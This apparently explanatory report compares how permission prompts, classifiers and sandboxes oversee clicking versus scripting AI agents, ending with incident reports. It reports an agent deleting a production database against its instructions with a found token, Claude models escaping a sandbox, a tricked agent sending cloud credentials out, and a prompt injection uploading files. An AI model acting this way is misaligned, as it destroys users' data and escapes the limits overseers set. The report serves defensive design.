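An agent that works by mouse and keyboard can sometimes undo a mistake by reversing its own clicks. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. The researchers returned an agent to an intermediate point in a task it had completed, led it into an error, and checked whether it could get back to that point.

A matching screenshot wasn't enough to prove recovery, because a hidden settings file could still be different. The researchers also replayed the remaining actions from the successful run and checked whether they still completed the task. Anyone who judges an undo by looking at the screen could miss such hidden differences.

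Agents rarely tried to go back without being told to. Explicit instructions raised the recovery rate by about 18 percentage points on average, but even the best agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (both since superseded), often failed. A failed recovery can also cause new mistakes. One agent acted as if a font menu were still open when a terminal window was covering the screen.

In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) give the harness more of this work. Their system, TaskVM, records what the user wants to change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently show. It labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. If the user requests a rollback, TaskVM reverses what it can through the screen, for example by unticking a box, and compensates for other effects with steps such as sending a cancellation message. It marks the rest as impossible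 to undo automatically. If a colleague has changed a value in the meantime, TaskVM shows a conflict and leaves the decision to the user.

TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never restored it, in three trials for one and five for the other, because they had no restore function. The trials are few. TaskVM's additional checking also slowed it down, and over the whole benchmark it took about 2.2 times as long as the agent that simply clicked.

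### Recovering the invoices

Suppose the agent used the wrong cut-off date and archived all 240 invoices too early. If the office has a list of the files it moved, a script can put them back:

```
for name in moved_by_agent:
    old_place = "/shared/invoices/" + name
    archived = "/shared/archive/" + name
    if exists(archived) and not exists(old_place):
        move(archived, "/shared/invoices")
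    else:
        print("Check by hand:", name)
```

The list matters because the archive also contains invoices that belong there. The direct script could have written the list with one extra line. After a run of clicks, the office would have to get it from the document program's history or reconstruct it from screenshots. The agent could use a "Restore" button if the program has one, but clicking through 240 invoices might take as long as archiving them did.

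If a colleague has added a payment note to an invoice since the run, moving the files back keeps the note. Restoring a snapshot of the shared folder would erase it, along with any invoice that arrived after the snapshot. The script also includes a check that prevents it from overwriting a new file with the same name.

The emails are harder to deal with. Once the invoices are back in their old folder, the 240 messages saying "Archived" are false, so the office needs to send 240 corrections. If it then reruns the job with the right date, some owners may receive a third message. The office should also keep its record of sent emails outside the snapshot, because restoring the folder would otherwise erase that record and a later run could send the same messages again.

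A script can avoid most of this by sending the emails last:

```
invoices = list(old_invoices("/shared/invoices"))
for invoice in invoices:
    move(invoice, "/shared/archive")
wait_for_approval()    # someone checks the archive
for invoice in invoices:
    send_email(invoice.owner, "Archived: " + invoice.name)
```

If the person finds a mistake at the pause, the office only has to move files. This order is difficult for an agent that clicks, because the document program removes archived invoices from the list. Unless the archive has its own "Notify owner" button, the agent has to send each email first, so someone who stops it partway still has emails to correct.

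## What permission systems approve: apps, commands or whole scripts

When the reordered invoice script pauses for approval, a single "yes" lets it send all 240 emails. Another system might ask about each email separately, or ask once at the start whether the agent may use the document program. These are all approval prompts, which ask a person to allow an action before it runs. They differ in the unit of permission, or how much one "yes" covers.

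### Units of permission

If the office approves applications, the agent asks once for permission to use the document program and can then press any of its buttons. If the office confirms every outgoing message, it gets 240 prompts. If the agent has one tool for archiving an invoice and another for emailing its owner, the office can allow archiving without a prompt and require one for emailing. If the agent submits the direct script as one piece of code, a single prompt covers 240 moves and 240 emails.

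Some products combine several units of approval. Claude Code lets users write rules for command patterns, file paths, web domains and named tools, according to Anthropic's permission guide as of November 2026. The rule `Bash(git log *)`, for example, lets Claude view a project's history without asking but doesn't cover other Git commands. The named tools can include typed tools, which take their arguments in fixed fields and usually reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Claude Code applies rules that refuse an action before rules that allow it, so a narrow permission can't create an exception to a broad ban.

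When Claude works through the screen, the user approves one application at a time. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the company blocks some sensitive applications by default, including trading platforms.

Microsoft limits agents by website or application in one product and by a group of folders in another. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* covers Copilot Studio, a service for building business agents. By default, these agents can use any website or application on their machine, but the person who builds one can limit it to an approved list. The feature left preview in May 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a separate workspace in Windows where each agent has its own user account. Windows asks before an agent opens files in the user's six personal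 folders, such as Documents and Downloads, but the user must allow or refuse access to all six together.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a finer unit of approval, based on an open-source framework called enclawed. Agents load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that declare the capabilities they need. A capability is a type of effect with a target, such as deleting files in one folder, contacting one server or making a payment. The software checks every tool call against the declared list. If nobody has verified the skill, a person must approve every irreversible call. If an authorized reviewer has verified it, the software approves the irreversible calls on the list and records them.

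| System | Date of documentation | Unit of permission | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November 2026 | Command pattern, file path, web domain or typed tool | Saved rules, then the user or a classifier |
| Claude's computer use | Undated | Application | User |
| OpenAI's structured computer tool | Undated, covers GPT-6 Astra | One mouse or keyboard action | Developer's code |
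| OpenAI's code execution | Undated, covers GPT-6 Astra | Whole script | Developer's code |
| Google's computer-use tool | September 2026 | One action | Google's safety system, then the user |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | March 2026 | Website or application | Person who builds the agent |
| Windows agent workspace | December 2025 | Six personal folders together | User |
| Enclawed | May 2026 | Declared capability, checked at each tool call | Skill's verification level, then a written policy or a person |

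### When an action becomes a script

A harness can check a structured action before running it because the action has a known type and fixed fields. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, an agent writes a note in a text editor. The harness allows the agent only to type that exact note, select all the text and save the file. It also brings the editor to the front before each action so that the input doesn't go to another window.

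A script reaches the harness as a single string. In OpenAI's sample code for this route, the harness checks that the model has called the tool named `exec_py` and then sends the string to be run. Developers have to add their own permission rules in the environment that runs it. The tool's name doesn't show whether the string contains three clicks or the whole invoice job. In a harness like Chen and colleagues', where clicks and shell commands share one tool, the name doesn't distinguish clicks from shell commands either.

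If Claude joins several shell commands together, Claude Code requires permission for each one, so a rule for one program doesn't extend to the next. In the mode that relies on manual approval, Claude Code also asks about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. But Anthropic warns that a rule that blocks a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". Commands with different text can have the same effect, so matching on text is unreliable. Similarly, rules about files cover Claude's own file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, but not the files that a Python script opens while it runs.

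Developers can instead put the check inside the functions that a script calls. For the invoices, the office's mail function could refuse any address that isn't on an approved list:

```
def send_email(owner, text):
    if owner not in approved_owners:
        raise PermissionError(owner)
    mail_service.send(owner, text)
```

This check applies no matter how the script gets an address, but only if the script can't change the list or send mail another way. OpenAI therefore advises developers to give scripts only the capabilities the task requires, including a way to pause for confirmation. When an agent uses typed tools, it advises them to enforce permissions in the function or server that performs the operation.

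Enclawed's check also depends on how the agent does the work. If the agent handles the invoices through typed calls, the check covers each file change and each message. If the agent starts a separate program to do the whole job, the check would cover only the request to start that program.

A developer can also restrict the agent's credentials. If its mail account can save drafts but not send them, neither a script nor a click can send the 240 emails from that account. In Copilot Studio, agents use their builder's credentials by default. Microsoft warns that if the builder shares such an agent, anyone who uses it can act with the builder's access on the machine the agent uses.

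The operating system can also enforce limits on a script without anyone having to understand it. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) notes that agents often generate complex code for each request. Its answer is Microsoft Execution Containers, which let developers set limits that Windows enforces while the code runs. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that the containers became generally available in October 2026.

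### What an approved click can do

Approving an application approves everything its buttons can do. If the office allows the agent to use the document program, the agent can press "Archive" and "Notify owner", but also any "Delete" or "Share with everyone" button the program has. A harness that approves a terminal window without limiting what the agent types there also approves the shell.

A click can also have effects outside the approved application. In Anthropic's example, a link in an email program opens in Chrome, which the user never allowed Claude to use. Anthropic's software can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't stop the link from opening. Copilot Studio's approved list has a similar gap, because it restricts where an agent can act but not what it can open. In Microsoft's example, an agent limited to the Edge browser and Microsoft's website can still open the search engine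 Bing, though it can't click anything there.

A click is a smaller unit to approve than an application, but it can be just as hard to interpret. The action `click(x=905, y=88)` presses "Archive" only if that button is at those coordinates. Google's models write a statement of intent for each click, but the statement can be wrong if the model has misread the screen.

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving the agent tools that name their targets. OpenAI suggests a browser tool that selects page elements with locators, which use properties such as an element's label instead of its coordinates. A harness could then read the word "Archive" in the request and allow that button while refusing "Delete". The label still wouldn't show everything the button does. For example, "Archive" might email the file's owner as well as move the file.

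### Which actions need confirmation

OpenAI advises developers to have the user confirm before an agent buys something, transmits data, destroys something or takes any other step that is hard to undo. It counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmission, because a website can collect text before anyone presses "Submit". A prompt that appears just before that click may therefore be too late to stop the data from being shared.

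Google's sample instructions tell the agent to fill in the payment form or write the message, then ask before the final click on "Send". The person can then check a finished message instead of approving a vague request to begin, but this is less suitable for a form that asks for a client's bank details, which the agent would enter before asking.

Google's safety system can also request confirmation for actions in seven categories, including making payments, sending messages, changing data and accepting legal terms. Developers can turn off some categories, although the system may still request confirmation in some cases. "Notify owner" would probably count as sending a message, so the invoice job could produce 240 prompts. A developer who turned off that category to avoid them could also lose the prompt for an email to the wrong person.

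An approval prompt is easier to place among clicks than inside a script. The harness receives a click on "Send" as a separate action, so it can wait for approval before carrying it out. Once a script is running, the harness can't hold back an individual email unless the script or the mail function includes a pause.

Some instructions deliberately remove the confirmation prompt. Microsoft's sample invoice-processing task for Copilot Studio tells the agent to submit the form, "no confirmation needed". Copilot Studio's human supervision feature emails a reviewer when the agent detects instructions that might be meant to manipulate it, and stops the run if nobody replies before the time limit. Because the feature is designed for malicious instructions, it probably wouldn't respond to a mistake about which invoices to archive. Microsoft cautions that a reviewer who didn't start the run probably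 can't see what the agent has been doing, and so can't properly judge the request.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. The figure was 97 percent in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

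Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept every kind of request automatically. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

Better evidence comes from a coding study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may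 have been less careful.

If the invoice agent asked about every email, the user would reach the fiftieth prompt about a fifth of the way through the job. A single prompt for the whole script would avoid this repetition, but the user would have to find any mistake in the code.

Many users reduce prompts by approving more at once. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed every shell command and another 43 percent had rules for interpreters, the programs that run scripts. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. A rule that allows Python, for example, covers any Python script the agent writes later, including one that sends 240 emails. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts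 turned off, although rules that block an action still apply in that mode.

Metere argues that asking a person to approve every irreversible call leads to rubber-stamping, and that reviewers should verify skills before agents use them. Verifying skills in advance would suit an office that runs the same invoice script every month, since someone could test the script once and approve that exact version. This check helps less with a script the agent has just written for a single job.

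### Classifiers that replace prompts

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. Claude can read files and edit those inside its project without a check, but shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them. Auto mode also sets aside rules that would allow any script to run.

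The version Anthropic described in March works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully before making the final decision. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. It also doesn't see the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain malicious instructions.

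This design suits scripts better than clicks. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can examine the code. A click would appear only as a pair of coordinates, because the screenshot is the result of an earlier call and the classifier doesn't receive results. The classifier could still miss a faulty cut-off date in the invoice job if a colleague wrote `old_invoices` and Claude only read it, because the function's code would also be in a result.

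Anthropic has published error rates from several tests, the first three from March and the others from August:

| Test | Number of cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
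| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not stated | Missed 7% |

The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to an agent that makes an honest mistake, but it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, an office that asks an agent to archive old invoices and tell their owners may not want it to send 3,000 emails.

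Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the files and destinations involved. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the old one caught. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which auto mode missed most of the risky actions in deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

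In the study of testers, the classifier did far better than the people. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. The classifier alone stopped 89.0 percent of the 1,053 commands, and adding a prompt for every command would have raised that only to 89.6 percent, or 943 commands. A person who saw only a few prompts, about the most serious actions, might read them more carefully than these testers did.

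Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm ratings also came from a model, not a person.

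Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious text in web pages and other material could take control of an agent. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was 0.09 percent, so most of the Claude models' resistance in this test came from the models and not the classifier. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 percent of attempts succeeded in Codex's Auto-review mode, which has a similar purpose to auto mode, and 19.03 percent succeeded with full access. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. The OpenAI models were more vulnerable on browser tasks that used screenshots than on tasks whose tools returned text.

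Replacing prompts with a classifier also gives people fewer opportunities to notice that something is wrong. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. An agent would never reach either limit if the classifier allowed all its mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

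### Whether typed tools cost capability

Typed tools make permission simpler because the harness can read the operation's name and arguments. Developers may still prefer a command line if it helps agents complete more tasks. Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested this for the AI company Scale in *MCP vs. CLI*. They created 50 long office tasks and offered the same operations either as typed MCP tools or as shell commands generated from those tools, so differences in what the tools could do couldn't explain the results.

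The interface mattered for older models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17.7 percent of data-heavy tasks with commands and 8.5 percent with typed tools. On lighter tasks, which involved precise lookups and updates, it completed 7.3 percent with commands and 11.8 percent with typed tools. The newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 performed about equally well with either interface. Better models made fewer mistakes in choosing tools and filling in arguments, so using a command line helped less.

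| Model | Interface | Average turns per run | Median time | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Typed tools | 16.0 | 423 s | $18.90 |
| Opus 4.8 | Commands | 42.2 | 597 s | $25.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Typed tools | 22.0 | 223 s | $25.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | Commands | 45.2 | 267 s | $12.80 |

Both models took longer with commands, partly because they had to look up how each command worked. Using commands raised the cost for one model and lowered it for the other, which Hou and colleagues attribute to the harnesses. The harness for Opus saved large results to files, while the one for GPT-5.5 sent them to the model again with later calls. The costs per solved task are all high because the agents usually failed. Dividing the cost per run by the cost per solved task implies success rates of about 14 to 16 percent.

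When models could use both interfaces, they almost always chose typed tools. Some models were most reliable when required to use commands for broad searches and typed tools for precise reads and all changes. This division would also help oversight, since the agent could search freely while the harness received every change as a named operation.

These results show that typed tools don't necessarily make current models less capable when a tool exists for every operation the task requires. They don't show that typed tools can replace scripts everywhere, because the commands in the test could do nothing that the typed tools couldn't. Ready-made commands can leave large gaps, as they did in *GUI vs. CLI*, and an agent without a suitable tool has to use the screen or write a free-form script.

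A typed tool can also be as broad as a script. If the office provides `archive_invoice(id)` and `notify_owner(id)`, the agent needs 480 calls, and the harness can check each one. A single call to `archive_and_notify(before_date)` would do the whole job. The approval prompt for that call would show the cut-off date, which the direct script leaves out. It would also need to list the invoices and recipients for a person to see what they were approving.

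## Where clicks and scripts are confined

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach even when nobody notices a problem, whereas an approval prompt works only if the person answering it does. If the invoice script can write to only two folders, for example, a mistyped path can't damage files in any other folder. But many products confine only an agent's clicks or only its scripts. The scripts may run in a sandbox while the clicks act on the user's real desktop. In other setups, an agent clicks inside a disposable virtual machine while a coding agent runs scripts with a developer's full access.

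### What a sandbox controls

A sandbox can control files, processes, network connections and credentials such as passwords and access keys, and Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands can limit all four. According to Anthropic, when the sandbox is on, a command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Any program the command starts has the same limits. Network traffic has to go through a proxy that allows connections only to approved domains, and the list of approved domains starts empty.

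The limits on reading are much looser. By default, a command can read most files on the computer, including those that contain credentials. The user can block access to those files or, in some cases, replace an access key with a placeholder. The command then receives only the placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real key into requests to approved servers. A faulty script can still misuse the key on those servers, but it can't read the key and pass it on.

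The sandbox is off by default and doesn't run directly on Windows. If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. Claude may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, this normally requires the user's approval, but a saved rule that allows the command also allows the retry. A rule that covers every Python script would therefore let Claude retry any of them outside the sandbox without a prompt. Users can turn retries off. One reason to do so is that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

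### Accounts, containers and virtual machines

Restricting individual commands is the lightest form of confinement. The alternatives separate more of the agent's work from the user's computer.

| Method | What it confines | What it still shares with the user's computer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction on a command | The command and any programs it starts | Operating system and most readable files | Claude Code's shell sandbox |
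| Separate user account | Everything that runs under the account | Operating system, shared programs and folders open to all users | Windows agent workspace |
| Container | A group of programs with their own view of the files | The kernel (the core of the operating system) and any attached folders | Claude Code's example development container |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system with its own kernel | Any attached folders and network access | Code that Claude Cowork runs |

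Among the options in Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a virtual machine gives the strongest separation but takes the most work to set up. Strong separation can also interfere with the task. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains that the company considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, but rejected it partly because Codex needs to work on the user's actual project with the user's own tools.

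OpenAI's first prototype instead ran commands under the user's account and told programs to send their network traffic to a dead address. A program that ignored this setting could still connect. Windows Firewall could enforce a block, but it couldn't apply one to only the agent's commands while they ran as the user. OpenAI therefore created two extra accounts, one with firewall rules that block outgoing traffic and one without.

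A separate account can also confine clicks. In the experimental Windows agent workspace, the agent's account has its own desktop session, so the agent can click there while the person uses the computer. By default, the agent can use any application installed for all users. Microsoft says this setup is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations.

Confinement can also make an agent harder to monitor. Companies often run software that checks employees' computers for suspicious activity, but this software can't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring.

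### Confined scripts, unconfined clicks

In Claude Code, a script can be more confined than a click. Shell commands can run in the sandbox, while computer use acts on the user's actual desktop, with access to the applications the user has approved. The difference is greater in Claude Cowork, where code runs in a virtual machine that can access only selected folders. Anthropic warns that when the same agent clicks, there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications".

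If an agent runs a sandboxed shell command to delete a spreadsheet outside its project folder, the command fails. But if the user has approved Finder, the Mac's file manager, the agent can drag the same spreadsheet to the trash. The approval prompt includes warnings that Finder can read or write any file and that access to a terminal window is equivalent to shell access. Anthropic also limits Claude to clicking in terminal windows, which should stop it from typing commands there.

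In OpenAI's Codex, too, shell commands follow the sandbox settings, but clicks can change applications and system settings outside the project. Codex can't operate terminal applications or its own window through the screen, because doing so could bypass its security policies. OpenAI says that changes made in a desktop application may not appear in Codex's review pane until the application saves them to disk and the project tracks them. A reviewer who relies on that pane could therefore miss a click's effects.

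Some scripts can get around the sandbox by controlling other applications. On a Mac, a script can do this through messages called Apple Events, which Claude Code's sandbox blocks by default. If the user allows them, a sandboxed command can start an application that runs outside the sandbox or, with a further permission from macOS, send instructions to one that is already open.

### Confined clicks, unconfined scripts

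Developers who build their own agents often have the opposite arrangement. OpenAI recommends an isolated browser or virtual machine, a fresh browser profile, and a list of permitted sites and actions. Anthropic suggests a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. In one of OpenAI's samples, the agent works in a temporary browser that blocks all page requests. The harness accepts only screenshots and left clicks on one control, and it rechecks the control's position just before each click in case the page has moved.

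A coding agent on a developer's laptop may have far more access. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that such agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. Those permissions can give the agent access to saved keys for company servers, which its task may not need.

Anthropic tested this danger in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's credentials for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The result covers only one prompt, but it shows that judging intent isn't enough, because the instruction came from the user and a classifier had nothing unusual to catch.

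Limits on file or network access would have stopped the theft, but the shell sandbox's default settings would have let the command read the credentials, and in manual mode the employee could have approved the connection. Blocking the credentials file in advance would have been safer.

### How much access a task needs

An ordinary desktop gives an agent much more access than most tasks require. Huang and colleagues, who built the forkable desktop TClone, found that a desktop exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files, while people and agents doing OSWorld tasks used roughly a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files.

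Huang and colleagues record which files and system calls an application uses while a person operates it, then limit the agent to those. This suits clicking better than scripting, because people doing a job by hand don't usually run Python scripts. Installing software and configuring the operating system are harder still to cover this way because they need irregular access across many files, so the researchers say these tasks need a separate policy.

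A recording of an office worker handling the invoices in the document program would probably show everything a clicking agent needs. An agent running the direct script would also need Python and a way to send mail. Narrow limits would keep either agent out of the payroll files, but both would still have access to the invoices.

### Effects beyond the sandbox

A sandbox on one computer doesn't limit what a remote service does when it receives a valid request. If an agent clicks "Send" in a logged-in browser inside a virtual machine, the mail service sends the message from the user's account. A script that sends the message using an access key has the same effect. Deleting the virtual machine afterwards doesn't recall the message.

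A list of approved domains offers only partial protection. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit a flaw in Claude Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The domain check didn't stop the upload because Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers to work.

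Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that accepts only the access token issued to that virtual machine. The company now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function it offers. If the office approves its mail service's domain, the invoice script can send anyone any message its key allows. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the requested domain but not the encrypted contents of the connection, and a program can sometimes disguise its real destination.

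Limits set by the remote service apply wherever the agent runs. Scripts are often easier to limit this way, because many services can issue a key for one narrow purpose, while a logged-in browser usually has all of the user's permissions. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, for instance, the user's main GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, and the agent gets narrower credentials for the repository. A clicking agent can have similar limits if the office gives it a separate account with few permissions.

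### Fewer prompts, and fewer chances to object

By Anthropic's own measurement, sandboxing reduced permission prompts in its product Claude Code by 84 percent, but the company doesn't explain how it made the comparison. OpenAI's *Sandbox* also says that sandboxing reduces approval fatigue, but gives no figure. According to Wiesen, before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access without approvals.

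Fewer prompts may make people more attentive to those that remain, but the 84 percent figure doesn't measure whether they catch more mistakes. Anthropic also found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting depends on noticing a problem in time, which is difficult with a fast script.

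Removing prompts also gives users fewer chances to catch mistakes inside the permitted folders. In the sandbox's automatic mode, most shell commands can change project files without the user's approval, even when the same change made with Claude Code's editing tool would require it. A confined script can therefore overwrite a project file without a prompt, and there is usually no checkpoint to restore it from.

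### Confining the invoice agent

To confine the direct script, the office could use these Claude Code settings:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "allowWrite": ["/shared/invoices", "/shared/archive"],
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    },
    "network": { "allowedDomains": ["mail.example.com"] }
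  }
}
```

The second and third settings stop Claude Code from starting without the sandbox and from retrying commands outside it. The file settings add the two invoice folders to the places the script can write, and block it from reading the user's home folder except for the project. The last setting approves the mail service in advance, so the script can send all 240 emails without a prompt. Without it, Claude Code in manual mode prompts the user at the first connection, but a single "Yes" covers the rest of the session.

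The script's mail function also has to use the proxy. A direct connection fails even though the domain is approved.

The office could confine the clicking agent to a virtual machine that contains only the document program, with no personal files or browser logins. The machine would have network access only to the services the program needs. The program's account could allow archiving and notifying but not deleting or sharing.

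| Possible harm | Confined script | Confined clicking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging files elsewhere on the office computer | Mostly blocked | Blocked |
| Reading saved passwords on the office computer | Blocked if they are in the home folder | Blocked |
| Sending invoices to an unapproved server | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked |
| Misusing other functions of the document program | Blocked unless the script can access the program | Possible if the account allows them |
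| Archiving the wrong invoices | Possible | Possible |
| Sending false messages or emailing the wrong people | Possible | Possible |
| Revealing one client's prices to another by email | Possible | Possible |

The last three harms remain because both agents need to move real invoices and send real emails. Giving the agents a copy of the folder and a mail account that can only save drafts would prevent these harms, but a person would then have to copy the approved changes back and send the drafts.

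## What incident reports show

When an agent destroys someone's data, the first public account usually comes from the person who lost it, often before anyone knows what they can recover. News reports attributed four such losses in 2026 to agents that ran, or may have run, commands. In a fifth case, from February 2025, the agent clicked. The question in each case is whether an agent that clicked would have done the same damage.

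### The PocketOS database

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The company's founder described the loss the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

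The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups Railway kept in the same volume. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

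When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he didn't know whether Railway could recover anything else. On Sunday he reported that the data was back. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway had separate offsite copies for disasters such as a data center failure. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. PocketOS got its data back but lost about two days and a lot of work.

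Reports disagree about the credential. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. This is almost certainly wrong, because Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token, and the command they both published went to a Railway address.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane created his token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could delete a database. He argues that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but concedes that the company didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion. But those limits only restrict where a token works, so Crane's complaint that he couldn't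 create one just for domains still seems fair.

Nobody asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running shell commands, so it is unclear whether someone approved the request or no prompt appeared. He quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but the agent wrote this afterwards, in answer to his question, so it is weak evidence of why it acted.

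Crane and Railway agree that the agent found a powerful token on a developer's computer and that one request deleted the volume immediately. They agree on this even though both had reasons to shift the blame, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure.

### Railway's dashboard and its programming interface

Railway's customers can delete a volume by clicking in a web dashboard or by sending a request to Railway's application programming interface (API), which scripts use. Before the PocketOS incident, the two methods had very different safeguards. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes the dashboard's safeguards.

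| Safeguard | Dashboard | API before the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Review | User deploys the deletion as a separate step | None |
| Identity check | Administrator, with two-factor authentication if configured | A token with enough access |
| Notice | Email to administrators | None |
| Time to undo | 48 hours | None |

The API's lack of a recovery period also affected a customer whose post, *Postgress volume lost*, mentions no AI agent. On April 13, the customer, who posts as antjanlaban (2026), was trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes and used the same `volumeDelete` request on the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period covered only dashboard deletions and that the API's documentation warned of permanent deletion.

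If the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume through the dashboard, Crane would have had almost the full 48 hours to restore it. The agent could have completed the review step itself, so a confirmation alone might not have helped. Two-factor authentication would have been a stronger barrier, because the agent would have needed a code from a person's phone or another device. The agent might not have reached the dashboard, since the token it found was for the API and may not have let it log in to the website.

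Clicking would therefore probably have made this loss easy to reverse, but only because Railway protected deletions made by clicking better than those made through its API. A script can have the same protection. Railway announced on May 1 that API deletions now also take 48 hours to become permanent (Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026)).

Railway's command-line tool now has some built-in safeguards. According to Railway, its command for deleting a file from a volume will not run when an AI agent calls it. The documentation describes no such restriction on the command for deleting an entire volume. That command prompts for confirmation, but a script can skip the prompt by adding `--yes`.

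### A live database treated as a test copy
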